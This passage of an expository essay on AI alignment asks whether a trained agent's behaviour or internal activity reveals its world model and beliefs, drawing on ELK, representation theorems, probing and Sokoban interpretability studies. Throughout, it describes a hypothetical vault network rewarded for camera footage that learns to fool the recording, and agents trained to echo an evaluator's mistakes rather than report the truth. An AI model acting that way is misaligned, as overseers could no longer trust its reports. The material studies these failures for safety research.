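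Cifuentes also found simpler offers that work for deterministic agents. The owners could ask for either one jam or a run of s free swings. With a jam rate of 0.3, the chance of three free swings in a row is 0.34 and the chance of four is 0.24, so an optimal network chooses the free swings when s is 3 and the jam when s is 4. From these two choices, the owners can infer that the jam rate is between about 0.28 and 0.32, a narrower range than the ten swings gave. With longer runs, the error falls roughly as (log n)/n, faster than the limit in Theorem 1.

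More surprisingly, Cifuentes showed that the theorem still holds if the agent can't see which state it is in. With no deadline, a network with its camera unplugged can send commands at random and will sooner or later have swung the panel ten times. Only the choice of lamp matters, and to choose well the network needs to know the jam rate. It could achieve the goal without ever detecting that it had. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick.

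This extension depends on goals defined by the true state of the environment. If goals are defined only by what the agent observes, an agent can be optimal without knowing the transition probabilities. In the extreme case where every state looks the same to the agent, the transitions don't affect whether it succeeds.

This is a serious problem for using the theorem on the SmartVault. The owners might write a goal as "the diamond is in the room at dawn", but if they score each trial from the recording, training makes the network competent at "the recording shows the diamond at dawn". If they then offer it a choice between at most three thefts in ten nights and more than three, its choice may reveal only how often thefts show up on camera. To confirm that the network was competent at goals about the real diamond, the owners would have to count the thefts that the camera missed, and if they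 could do that, they would not need to query the network. They could check its competence on easy nights and hope that it carried over to the others, but the human simulator also passes every test on easy cases.

Nayebi used tests about future observations and reached a more cautious conclusion about partial observation. When an agent can't see the state, its chance of success is an average over the states it might be in, and different hidden dynamics can produce the same averages. Its choices may therefore not reveal the true transition probabilities. But a competent agent needs a memory that distinguishes histories leading to different predictions on its tests. If the vault's goals depended on predicting the footage, it would have to keep track of whether the panel was across the lens, as the original SmartVault's predictor does.

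### Consequences that an agent can ignore

Even an agent that sees everything can be optimal at fairly long goals without knowing about rare events. Suppose one in a thousand swings of the panel shakes the diamond off its pedestal. For an optimal agent and goals of depth 101, the theorem allows an error of about 0.0045 in the estimate of that probability, over four times its true value.

A depth of 101 corresponds to 50 swings. At a rate of one fall per thousand swings, the diamond has a 95% chance of surviving all 50, so an optimal agent would choose "no falls" over "at least one fall". It would make the same choice at any rate up to about 1.4%, so the estimate would be zero for all of these rates. Distinguishing a rate of one in a thousand from zero requires offers that involve at least 693 swings.

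Other offers might detect the accident with shorter goals. If a faulty lamp lit up half the time, the owners could ask for either one fall in one swing or ten successes in ten attempts to light the lamp. The ten successes have a chance of about 0.00098. But this would work only if the agent was competent at goals that even the best policy achieves about once in a thousand attempts, and training would seldom reward it for those.

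Deliberate tampering isn't necessarily rare in this sense. If the panel covers the lens on 99% of swings, the theorem puts a fairly tight limit on the error. The danger is in unlikely accidents and methods of tampering that work only occasionally. An agent can also fail to learn a consequence because none of its goals depends on it. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent distinguishes states that its goals never test.

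Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a related result about agents that adapt to changes in their environment rather than to new goals. An agent that can adapt to a large enough range of changes must have learned a causal model, which represents what influences what. The LessWrong post *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* explains the intuition. To keep control of a quantity while other things change, an agent must account for whatever directly influences that quantity, then for whatever influences those influences, and so on.

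This reasoning applies to everything that affects what the agent is trying to control. In the vault example, the agent is trying to control the picture, so an agent that kept earning its reward despite many changes to the building would have to know about the lens, the panel and the wiring. But the argument gives no reason to think it would know about a theft behind the panel, because the theft doesn't affect the picture.

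Richens and colleagues point out that an agent needs to know more to cope with change than to handle new goals. If the door lock and a warning light always change together, the agent can achieve goals about both without knowing which one controls the other. But once somebody disconnects the light, the agent needs that knowledge.

Some questions about consequences remain open even with perfect knowledge of the transition probabilities. Suppose thieves succeed on half of the nights when the panel swings and half of the nights when it doesn't. If the panel swung last night and the diamond was stolen, these figures don't determine whether leaving the panel alone would have saved the diamond. Leaving it alone might have saved the diamond on every such night, or on none of them. Nayebi proved that even optimal choices on all of the test goals do not, in general, settle questions like this.

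### Whether the agent has the model

Richens and colleagues write that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but that this does not show that the agent uses the model, for planning or anything else. They make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. The probabilities they recover are those of the real environment, unlike the subjective beliefs that representation theorems assign to an agent with consistent preferences.

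A network could work like a table, with a separate entry for each lamp offer. The entry is blue for k = 0, 1 and 2, and red for higher values. The owners can work out the jam rate from the table, but no entry contains it and the network never calculates it. The jam rate is like the address in Cummins's directions in this way. The table would also fail Evans's test for tacit knowledge, because damage could remove its entries one at a time. A network with a single state that registered the jam rate and influenced every choice of lamp would pass, even though it would make the same choices.

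A table becomes much less plausible as the range of goals grows. Cifuentes notes that the number of goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially with n, so no real network could store a separate entry for each. An agent competent at all of them would have to share information between goals. But the proof requires competence at only a small fraction of them, and a large network might be able to store separate entries for those. The best evidence that the agent itself has a model would therefore be success at many goals beyond those used in the extraction.

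### Taxi routes through an impossible Manhattan

A policy can also perform well even when its outputs do not seem to fit any sensible model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The networks learned to predict the next turn, not to earn a reward, but each can act as a goal-conditioned policy because it takes a starting point and a destination and produces turns.

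The network trained on shortest routes produced valid routes almost every time, and 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. Vafa and colleagues then tested whether it treated two routes to the same intersection as equivalent. Two taxis at the same intersection with the same destination can take the same onward routes, however they got there. A perfect map would score 1 on this test. The network scored 0.10, while one trained on random walks scored 0.50.

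Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other roads. When they added errors at the same rate to routes from the true map, the reconstruction was much closer to Manhattan, so random errors alone could not explain the false streets.

The weakness showed when the network had to handle detours. When the experimenters replaced 1% of turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 69%. With 10% replaced, it fell to 8%. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 74% of the time with three quarters of its turns replaced.

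Vafa and colleagues use a game to explain why legal moves are weak evidence of a model. Players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows, and any column with space is a legal move. A program that picks a column at random has no information about the board, but its move is legal in more than 99% of positions. The taxi networks had learned much more than this program, but their nearly perfect rate of legal moves could not show how much more.

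Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the random-walk network. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from the network's internal activity at least nine times out of ten. To check whether the network used this information, they edited its activity to represent the taxi as being at a different intersection, next to the destination. For 94% of the intersections they tested, the network chose the correct move from the new position more than half the time.

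The network made most of its illegal turns because it lost track of its position on the map. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity. Late in a long route, with the destination still far away, the signal for the true position can become so weak that the pattern for another intersection replaces it, and the network makes a turn that is legal only there. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct signal, success on a test with forced detours rose from 63% to 72%. Vafa and colleagues had therefore been right about the behaviour but wrong to infer from it that the network lacked a coherent map. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their own method could similarly miss a model in an agent that plans badly.

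In the shortest-route network, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 13% of intersections to the same standard, and they found little trace of which streets connect them. The network did have a pattern of activity that registered the direction of the destination and influenced its turns. It and the random-walk network both produced valid routes nearly always, so success on ordinary journeys did not show which one had learned the map.

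Training can make a reliable map more likely. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes networks that also learn to predict their own next internal state. The maps reconstructed from them look more like Manhattan. Beckmann and colleagues could read the next intersection after a legal move from such a network 95% of the time, compared with 82% for a network of the same size trained only to predict turns. The improvement came from adding a forecast to the training, and end-to-end training on reward doesn't include one.

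## Whether behaviour fixes what an agent believes

An observer can infer the panel's true jam rate from the network's choices, but those choices do not show that the network believes the rate is 0.3. A report is honest if it matches what the agent believes, whether or not the belief is true, so people who want honest reports need to know what the agent believes as well as the facts. A bare policy has no forecast to read out, so its behaviour is the obvious evidence of its beliefs. Decision theorists have long tried to derive beliefs from choices, and their results show how much an observer has to assume.

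### Probabilities from bets

Bruno de Finetti wrote in 1937 that the conditions under which someone would bet on an event reveal how probable they think it is. Frank Ramsey had made a similar proposal, and in 1954 Leonard Savage built the idea into a general theory of choice. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, describes this tradition as based on the promise that observers can identify beliefs from choices alone.

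Savage's agent does not know which of several states of the world is the true one. It chooses between acts, each of which gives some payoff in each state. If its preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, it chooses as though it were maximising

v(f) = Σ p(s) · u(f(s)),

where p(s) is the probability of state s, f(s) is the payoff of act f in that state, and u is the value of the payoff. Decision theorists call this kind of result a representation theorem. Savage's theorem appears to allow only one set of probabilities for each set of preferences. If so, owners could discover a policy's probabilities by offering it enough bets, even if nothing inside it looked like a forecast.

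The probabilities are unique only if the value of a payoff does not depend on the state in which the agent receives it. In the formula, u depends on the payoff but not on s. For people, the value often does depend on the state, since an umbrella is worth more in the rain. Savage's axioms rule out some forms of this dependence but not all. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* concludes that even if someone has probabilistic beliefs and obeys the axioms, it is "untestable" whether Savage's probabilities are the ones they hold.

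### Agents that make the same choices

Suppose bet A pays a if S is true, and bet B pays b if S is false. Three agents could value the bets like this:

| Probability of S | Value of each unit paid if S is true | Value of each unit paid if S is false | Value of bet A | Value of bet B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.8a | 0.2b |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 2a | 0.5b |
| 0.2 | 16 | 1 | 3.2a | 0.8b |

All three agents prefer A exactly when 4a is greater than b. They also make the same choices among all bets that pay x if S is true and y if it is false, because the second agent values each bet at 2.5 times what the first does, and the third values it at 4 times what the first does. An observer therefore cannot tell from an agent's choices whether it gives S a probability of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2.

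The same method works for any number of states. The observer replaces the probabilities p with any others, q, that give no state a probability of zero, and multiplies the value of payoffs in each state by p(s)/q(s). Every product of probability and value stays the same, so every choice does too. Ramsey started from an event that he took the agent to give a probability of one half, because the agent doesn't care which of two prizes it gets if the event happens and which it gets if it doesn't. But Baccelli points out that an agent could also be indifferent if it gave the event a probability of one third and valued payoffs twice as much when the event happened.

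Knowing how a network was trained may not be enough to determine what it believes. Suppose that each evening, before any footage arrives, the end-to-end SmartVault must either charge the panel's motor, which earns reward if a stranger comes, or clean the lens, which earns reward if nobody does. In one building, strangers come on 80% of nights and the right choice always earns 1. In another, they come on half of nights, and the right choice earns 4 when a stranger comes and 1 otherwise. REINFORCE multiplies each change to the network by the reward. On average, it therefore strengthens charging and cleaning in the ratio 0.8 to 0.2 in the first building and 2 to 0.5 in the second, which is the same ratio. Training could produce identical weights in both buildings, and then even someone inspecting the network could not tell which of the two rates it had learned.

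The same doubt applies to the lamp offers. An optimal network that values success equally under either lamp switches from blue to red at k = 3 if it believes the jam rate is 0.3. A network that believed the rate was 0.5, but valued success under the red lamp ten times as much, would make the same choice as the first network at every k. At k = 2 it would compare 10 × 0.05 for red with 0.95 for blue and choose blue, and at k = 3 it would compare 10 × 0.17 with 0.83 and choose red. An observer would still recover the true rate of about 0.3 from its choices, even though the network believed the rate was 0.5.

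An agent that can influence which state comes about gives more away. Suppose it puts the probability of S at 0.8 when it holds bet A, but works against S when it holds bet B and gets the probability down to 0.5. A rival description would multiply its probability for S by some factor x, multiply its probability for not-S by y, and adjust the values to compensate. The new probabilities must add up to 1 under both bets:

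0.8x + 0.2y = 1
0.5x + 0.5y = 1

The first equation alone has many solutions, including x = 0.625 and y = 2.5, which turn 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.5 and 0.5. The only solution to both equations is x = y = 1, which leaves the original probabilities unchanged. Baccelli proves that the same holds for any number of states if the agent's influence is varied enough.

This result is encouraging for the study of agents, because agents influence the world. However, the proof assumes that using this influence has no downside of its own for the agent, and that the value of a payoff does not depend jointly on the act and the state. The agent's choices cannot confirm the second assumption, and without it the original problem arises again for each act.

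Robert Nau, whom Baccelli quotes, concluded that true probabilities make sense only if theorists take them as given and learn about them from what people say. The overseers of an AI cannot rely on what the agent says in this way, because they want to know its beliefs to judge whether its statements are honest.

### Whether the simplest explanation is the right one

The agent with equal weights seems the simplest of the three in the table, which may be a reason to prefer it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* accepts that an agent's preferences could satisfy Savage's axioms and be quite disconnected from its beliefs, but suggests that the best explanation of those preferences is usually that the agent has the beliefs and desires in the representation. Meacham and Weisberg argue in *Rejecting Representationalism* that representation theorems cannot characterise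 degrees of belief. *Realism and representations in decision theory* holds that representations which determine the same preferences can differ psychologically. On that view, there may be a fact about which one is right, even if no choice reveals it.

Simplicity is a worse guide when the agent may be irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied how to infer people's preferences from their behaviour. They split a person into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's biases. They also assumed that the observer knows the whole policy and how the environment works, so further observation could not help. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, such as a planner that ignores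 the reward function and always produces the same policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann then asked whether the observer could find the right pair by choosing the simplest, measured by the length of the shortest program that describes it. They argue that these three pairs are about as short as any that reproduce the policy:

- a planner that always produces this policy, with a reward of 0 for everything
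- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the policy does

A sensible account of someone's aims and mistakes is likely to be longer than the simplest account that fits their behaviour. Another account of similar length fits the same behaviour equally well, with the opposite reward function and a planner that always picks the worst action for it. For example, a vault that keeps a diamond in the picture may want the diamond there and pursue this well, or may want it gone and reliably choose the worst way to remove it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions", such as a view of which mistakes are plausible, and cannot get these from observation alone.

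Armstrong and Mindermann's result is about preferences, but it also affects beliefs, because a planner's defects can include false beliefs. Their argument about simplicity is less conclusive than their theorem about planners, because a program's length depends on the programming language, and they have to restrict the argument to "reasonable" languages. An AI's developers can also examine its weights and training, which the observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's problem cannot do.

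### Acting as though something were true

Another approach is to define belief directly by behaviour. *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (2023) suggests, as a first attempt, that believing a proposition involves a disposition to reason and act in ways rationally consistent with its being true. On this account, as on Stalnaker's, what the vault believes depends on what it wants.

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a more exact test in 2023, in work on deception by AI systems. They say an agent believes something if it acts as though it had observed that it was true, and would act differently if it had observed that it was false. An experimenter can apply this test without first deciding what the agent wants. Suppose the vault's camera shows only a shadow on the door's frosted glass. If the network swings the panel, as it does when it sees a stranger clearly, and leaves the panel alone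 when it sees that nobody is there, then by this test it believes a stranger is at the door.

The test fails when behaviour does not vary. Suppose a thief replaced the diamond with a fake earlier in the evening, and the network would swing the panel at the next stranger whether or not it had seen the swap. Its behaviour is then no evidence that it believes the diamond is real or that it believes the diamond is fake. The network may have registered nothing, or it may have registered the swap and had no use for the information, as overtrained rats seem to know what a lever delivers without using that knowledge. The owners most want an answer in this kind of case, because training has given the network no reason to act on the truth.

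The test's result can also change when only the size of a prize changes. All three agents in the table choose bet A when A pays 1 and B pays 3. They would also choose A if they had observed that S is true, and B if they had observed that it is false, so by this test they believe S. If B pays 5 instead, they choose B and count as believing that S is false, even though the first agent still gives S a probability of 0.8. Varying the prizes would reveal the point at which each agent switches, but that point again depends on values as well as probabilities.

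### Using inferred beliefs to predict behaviour

Beliefs inferred from behaviour might still be useful for prediction, even if other beliefs also fit. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, take this view from Daniel Dennett. In their example, a bear hibernates as if it believes that cold weather makes food scarce, and describing it this way helps people anticipate what bears will do as the climate changes.

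Bellot and colleagues assume that an AI has a causal model of the world and chooses the action it predicts will bring the most utility. They define a belief as any statement of probability that follows from the model. They also assume that the AI is "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where observers have watched it. They then ask what the AI will do after something in that environment changes.

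In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called X and W. Blood pressure has two levels, and 40% of patients are at level 1. For this group, treatment X always works and treatment W works half the time. Now suppose that every patient also takes a drug that fixes blood pressure at level 1. For the 40% who were already there, the drug changes nothing, and X keeps its advantage, which amounts to 20% of all patients. But no data show how the other 60% would respond to either treatment with their blood pressure at level 1. The AI's model could predict that X would help all of them and W none, or the reverse. Its estimate of X's overall advantage could therefore be anything from

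0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8.

Since this range includes both positive and negative numbers, observers cannot tell which treatment the AI will choose. Bellot and colleagues give two models that fit all the data but disagree about which treatment works better. In one, with the drug, X works for 80% of patients and W for 20%, while in the other X works for 40% and W for 80%.

The range narrows if the new condition was common during training. If 90% of patients had been at level 1 and X had kept its advantage of 20% of all patients, the lowest possible estimate would be 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, and observers could be sure that the AI would not choose W. But Bellot and colleagues prove that observers cannot rule out any decision if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure will change, but not what.

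They also consider an AI that has come to pursue something other than the utility its observers measure. If nothing connects the two, its behaviour places no limit on what it will do in a new setting. Suppose instead that when the measured outcome is good, it is also good by the AI's own standard at least 90% of the time. The lowest possible estimate of X's advantage is then −0.64, compared with −0.4 when the observers know the utility and −1 when they know nothing about it.

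Some of this uncertainty would disappear if observers could watch the AI in the new setting, because the medical AI's choice of treatment there would rule out some of the models. But observing more settings would not distinguish the agents in the table, which make the same choices in all of them. Bellot and colleagues use the causal model to represent whatever process produces the behaviour, and do not claim that it describes the AI's actual cognitive architecture. A bare policy could therefore have "beliefs" in their sense even if no part of the network encoded them, and this would not make the predictions any worse.

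### An exact definition of honesty

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, use causal models to state the ELK problem precisely. They distinguish the true causal model of the environment from the agent's own model, which may be wrong. A question picks out a variable, Y, and an answer gives a value for it. The answer is truthful if Y really has that value. It is honest if no other value is more probable in the agent's model, given what the agent has observed:

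Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | o) for every possible value y′.

Here Pr_A is probability according to the agent's model, o is what it has observed, and y is its answer. One of their examples is a football referee who wrongly thinks that the linesmen have taken bribes. The linesmen correctly report that a player was onside, but the referee ignores them and makes a false but honest ruling that the player was offside.

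This definition is clear once the agent's model is given, but it can be impossible to apply when behaviour is the only evidence for the model. If the agents in the table are asked whether S is true, the agent at 0.8 must answer yes to be honest, the agent at 0.2 must answer no, and the agent at 0.5 may give either answer. An observer who knew only their choices could not tell which answer was honest for which agent.

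Paying for accurate forecasts would not remove the problem. Friedl and colleagues compare ELK with the study of scoring rules, which reward forecasters in such a way that they do best by stating their real probabilities. One such rule pays a forecaster who reports a probability r for S

1 − (1 − r)² if S is true, and 1 − r² if S is false.

Under a scoring rule, an agent that gives S a probability of 0.8 does best by reporting 0.8. An agent that gives S a probability of 0.5 but cares four times as much about its payment when S is true also does best by reporting 0.8. Scoring rules elicit honest forecasts if the forecaster's values are known and suitable. Friedl and colleagues point out that eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is different because training shapes the agent's values, and the agent must keep answering honestly when no payment depends on the answer.

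### The impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues call an agent "robustly capable" if it acts optimally after any change to the probabilities in its environment. They show that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable agent with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. This suggests that rewarding true answers could produce honesty, although a person or other evaluator has to judge which answers are true.

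If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent will give the evaluator's answer instead of its own. This is ARC's human simulator in a more general form, because the evaluator need not be human. The main theorem shows that a perfect record during training does not remove the danger. It has these conditions:

- The reward for an answer depends on whether it matches the evaluator's best guess.
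- The evaluator is never wrong in the training situations, but is wrong in some situation outside them.
- The training method is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in the training situations, so it might produce any of them.

Under these conditions, training may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator. The proof compares an agent that aims to give true answers with one that aims to agree with the evaluator. In training, both aims lead to the same answers, so both agents are optimal and the method does not favour either. Outside training, the evaluator makes a mistake, and the agent that aims to agree with it repeats the mistake.

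The theorem establishes only that this may happen, and gives no probability for it. The result depends mainly on the condition of indifference. A method that examined the inside of the network, or otherwise favoured agents that aim at the truth, would not meet that condition. Friedl and colleagues suggest using feedback from interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks. Their result makes ARC's informal worry precise, but it does not rule out every solution to ELK.

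The link Friedl and colleagues draw between capability and an accurate model is also limited. It relies on an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which takes the agent's utility function as given and covers only decisions that affect nothing in the environment except the agent's utility. Such decisions could include answering a question, but not swinging a panel. Friedl and colleagues cite later work that partly extends the theorem to decisions with wider effects.

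### When the agent's model has no such variable

The definition of honesty presupposes that the agent has a causal model. In an appendix on AI belief, Friedl and colleagues note that philosophers disagree about what beliefs are. Representationalists look for internal states that carry beliefs, while dispositionalists define beliefs by their connection with behaviour. Friedl and colleagues try not to take sides, and say that robustly capable agents can be understood as representing the world "either implicitly or explicitly".

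This neutrality does not weaken the impossibility theorem, which concerns what training can distinguish, but it matters more for judging whether a particular answer is honest. A representationalist takes the agent's model to be something in the network whose presence or absence researchers might discover, while a dispositionalist takes it to be whatever model fits the behaviour, and several may fit. The word "implicitly" also covers very different networks, from one with a single state for the jam rate to one that stores a separate response to each lamp offer.

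Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent's model contains the same variables as the true one. They acknowledge this as a limitation and ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that "does not map to anything in your world model". Suppose the vault's model has variables for the stranger, the panel and the picture, but none for the diamond, and the owners ask whether the diamond is in the room. Applying the definition requires comparing the probabilities that the vault's model gives to "yes" and "no", but the model gives no probability to either. If the vault said yes, it would be neither lying nor honest. It also could not reply that it has no view, because every answer in this framework is a value of some variable.

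Friedl and colleagues suggest that researchers might relax the assumption by using the framework in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025), which lets each agent have its own model of the situation and its own beliefs about the others' models. In one of their examples, a human is testing whether an AI reports its abilities truthfully, while the AI thinks the human can't see its abilities directly and is testing how capable it is. The framework can describe this mismatch, but it still assumes that each agent has a model. It might describe owners whose model includes the diamond and a vault whose model includes only the picture, but the owners would still need a way to translate their question into the terms of the vault's model.

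## What has been found inside agents trained without a predictor

The vault's owners can record the network's internal activity to help determine whether its model includes the diamond. Researchers have examined several trained agents this way. The best evidence comes from a network that learned a puzzle game by trial and error. It contained a plan of its coming moves and part of a model of what those moves do. Researchers have found much less about consequences that don't affect reward, which are the ones the vault's owners care about.

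### What a probe can show

At any moment, a network's activity is a long list of numbers. A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a particular fact from this list. A linear probe gives each possible answer k a score,

l_k = w_k · g,

where g is the network's activity and w_k is a list of weights learned from examples with known answers. The probe then picks the answer with the highest score.

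Suppose the vault's owners record the network on a thousand nights and train a probe to predict whether the panel will be covering the lens ten seconds later. If the probe does well on new nights, the network's activity contains enough information to make this prediction, but the network itself may not make it. The network might have one number, s, that is 1 when a stranger is at the door and 0 otherwise, and another, j, that is 1 when the panel is jammed and 0 otherwise. If it always tries to cover the lens when a stranger is there, the lens will be covered exactly when s − j is greater than 0.5. A linear probe can learn this rule and forecast perfectly from two facts about the present, even if no part of the network combines them.

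Researchers have several ways to check whether the network or the probe is doing the work:

- They can train the same kind of probe on the agent's raw observations. If it does as well there, the network's own processing has added nothing.
- They can train it on a network with random weights. Such a network still passes on scrambled information about its input, so a fact that a probe can read there is not something that training put in.
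- They can limit the size of the probe, or how much of the network it sees, so that it has little scope for working out the answer.
- They can alter the activity until the probe gives a different answer, and see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, stress the last of these checks, because a probe can detect information that the network never uses. But even an intervention can mislead. In the example, changing the activity in the direction the probe reads would raise s and lower j. The network would then swing the panel because it registered a stranger, and the owners might wrongly conclude that they had changed a forecast. To rule this out, they would need to know how the network produces the state they are reading.

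They would also need to know what the state is about. The vault's network could contain any of these:

- a state that registers the stranger at the door, which is a fact about the present
- a state that registers that the network is about to swing the panel, which is a fact about its own coming action
- a state that registers that the camera will then show a photograph, which is a consequence of the action

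Strangers, swings and photographs nearly always occur together in training, so a probe trained to find the photograph might be reading the stranger.

### A puzzle that needs foresight

In Sokoban, a player moves around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible to finish. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network to play the game by a model-free method. The design, called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has no component for predicting future boards. Its memory has the same layout as the board, with a separate set of numbers for each square, and the network can update this memory several times before each move.

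The training rule was a more elaborate relative of REINFORCE. In outline, it replaces the total reward with the amount by which the reward exceeded a critic's estimate:

θ ← θ + α · (G − v(h)) · ∇ ln π(a | h)

The critic and the policy share the same memory, so the DRC isn't quite a bare policy.

After a billion steps of training, the best version solved 99% of levels it had not seen before. It had trained on levels with four boxes but did almost as well with seven. On harder levels, it solved about 5% more when the researchers made it wait a few steps before its first move, which gave it time to compute but no new information. Guez and colleagues took what they called a behaviourist approach and treated such abilities as signs of planning, regardless of how the network produced them. But the networks trained on the two-step task had also behaved like planners, and later analysis suggested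 that they were using a shortcut.

### Reading a route off the board

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside a DRC that had trained for 250 million steps and could solve 97% of new levels. They guessed that it might track two things for every square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each could be up, down, left, right or never. The agent's steps are its future actions, and the boxes' movements are consequences of those actions.

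Their main probes had only 160 weights each and took as input just the 32 numbers that one layer of the network stored for a single square. Since the right answer for most squares is "never", Bush and colleagues scored the probes by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false detections. For box pushes, probes on the middle layer scored 0.91 to 0.93 in each direction. Probes given the contents of the square itself, rather than the network's activity, scored 0 in three directions and 0.31 in the fourth. Probes also given the contents of the eight surrounding squares scored only about 0.4.

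This is good evidence that the network, not the probe, does the forecasting. Whether a box will cross a given square depends on walls, boxes and targets all over the board. A linear probe that takes input from only one square can compute almost none of that, so the network must already have brought the relevant information to that square.

To find out whether the network uses the information, Bush and colleagues added a probe's weights to the activity for chosen squares:

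g′ = g + w_k

Researchers designed 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short route or a long one, and normally took the short one. They added the weights for "never" to the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to the start of the long route. The agent then took the long route and solved the level in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they altered. Random changes of similar size had this effect in about 30%. In another 200 levels, they tried to make the agent push a box by a longer route. This worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random changes.

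A third set of levels shows one part of the plan affecting another. A box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the near box straight onto its target blocks the corridor and loses the level. The DRC solved the vast majority of these 200 levels when it had extra time before moving, and none when it didn't. When Bush and colleagues instead made the network represent the agent as stepping into the corridor later on, it often moved the near box out of the way and solved the level without the extra time. This resembles the inferential integration that Stich required of beliefs, because a state about where the agent would walk changed what it did with a box.

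Bush and colleagues also trained probes on versions of the network saved during its first 50 million steps. The probes' scores rose mainly at the start of training, as the network began to benefit from extra time. This result can partly substitute for a comparison with random weights, but a barely trained agent may also move more erratically, which would make its future harder to predict from any network.

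### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC for two billion steps and found similar representations. Their probe for box pushes could foresee over 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened. They also measured how often the agent's action changed as intended when they altered the activity that a probe reads:

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Action changes as intended |
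|---|---|---|
| direction of the next box push from each square | 0.86 | 49% |
| direction of the agent's next move from each square | 0.72 | 7% |
| the next box | 0.74 | 6% |
| the next target | 0.54 | 5% |

The probes for the next box and for the agent's moves predict about equally well, but neither gives much control over the agent. Only the probe for box pushes has a large effect. Taufeeque and colleagues ran these tests on difficult standard levels, whereas Bush and colleagues got their much higher rates for walking routes in levels designed for the purpose.

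The success rate rises from 49% to 83% if a success means that the network accepted at least one of the three alternative directions for a push. The network tended to resist pushes that would have left a box stuck, which might mean it checks where a push would lead. Taufeeque and colleagues also suggest that it resisted because they had altered only one square, and the rest of the plan contradicted the change.

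A later study of the same trained network, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), showed much of how it produces these states. The researchers could read the plan without a probe. The network's memory consists of 96 grids, each laid out like the board. In 59 of them, which they call path channels, activity on a square marks the direction in which a box or the agent will move from there. When the researchers stopped these channels from carrying information from one step to the next, the share of levels solved fell by 58%. Doing the same to the other 37 grids reduced it by 11%, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41%.

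The connections between the channels form the routes. In a channel for pushes to the right, the weights spread activity from each square to the one on its right, which is where a box goes when the agent pushes it right. Other weights extend routes backwards from the targets or around corners. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a route and erase part of it, so that another route can replace it. If there are two routes for the same box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains. When the researchers cut the connections that cause this suppression in a level with two equally good routes, both stayed active.

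These weights encode part of a world model in the narrow sense, since they record how a box's position changes under each push. The network learned this without being trained to predict where a box would end up, and it applies it to pushes it evaluates and then rejects as well as to those it makes. The path channels therefore contain more than instructions for the next move. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of connection in four other networks they had trained separately.

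For this agent, the stronger reading of footnote 65 seems right for the boxes. If a reporter said that the network expected to push a box onto the left-hand target, something inside the network would make that report correct or incorrect. But some of the network's information is tacit. The network generally takes shorter routes, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that the activity in the path channels doesn't reflect a route's length. The network tends to settle on a shorter route because connecting the box to the target that way takes fewer updates.

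It is less clear how far the result extends to other agents. Sokoban has simple local rules, and the DRC's memory has the same shape as the board, so plans are easy for the agent to store and for researchers to find. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a small version of Pac-Man and in a Sokoban network without recurrent memory, but they say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

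### A square that makes no difference to the reward

The walls, boxes and targets in the DRC's plan all affect its reward. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) painted a random empty square of the Sokoban board blue, which affected neither the game nor the reward, and tried to predict whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. They also tried to predict the agent's next five actions, and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right.

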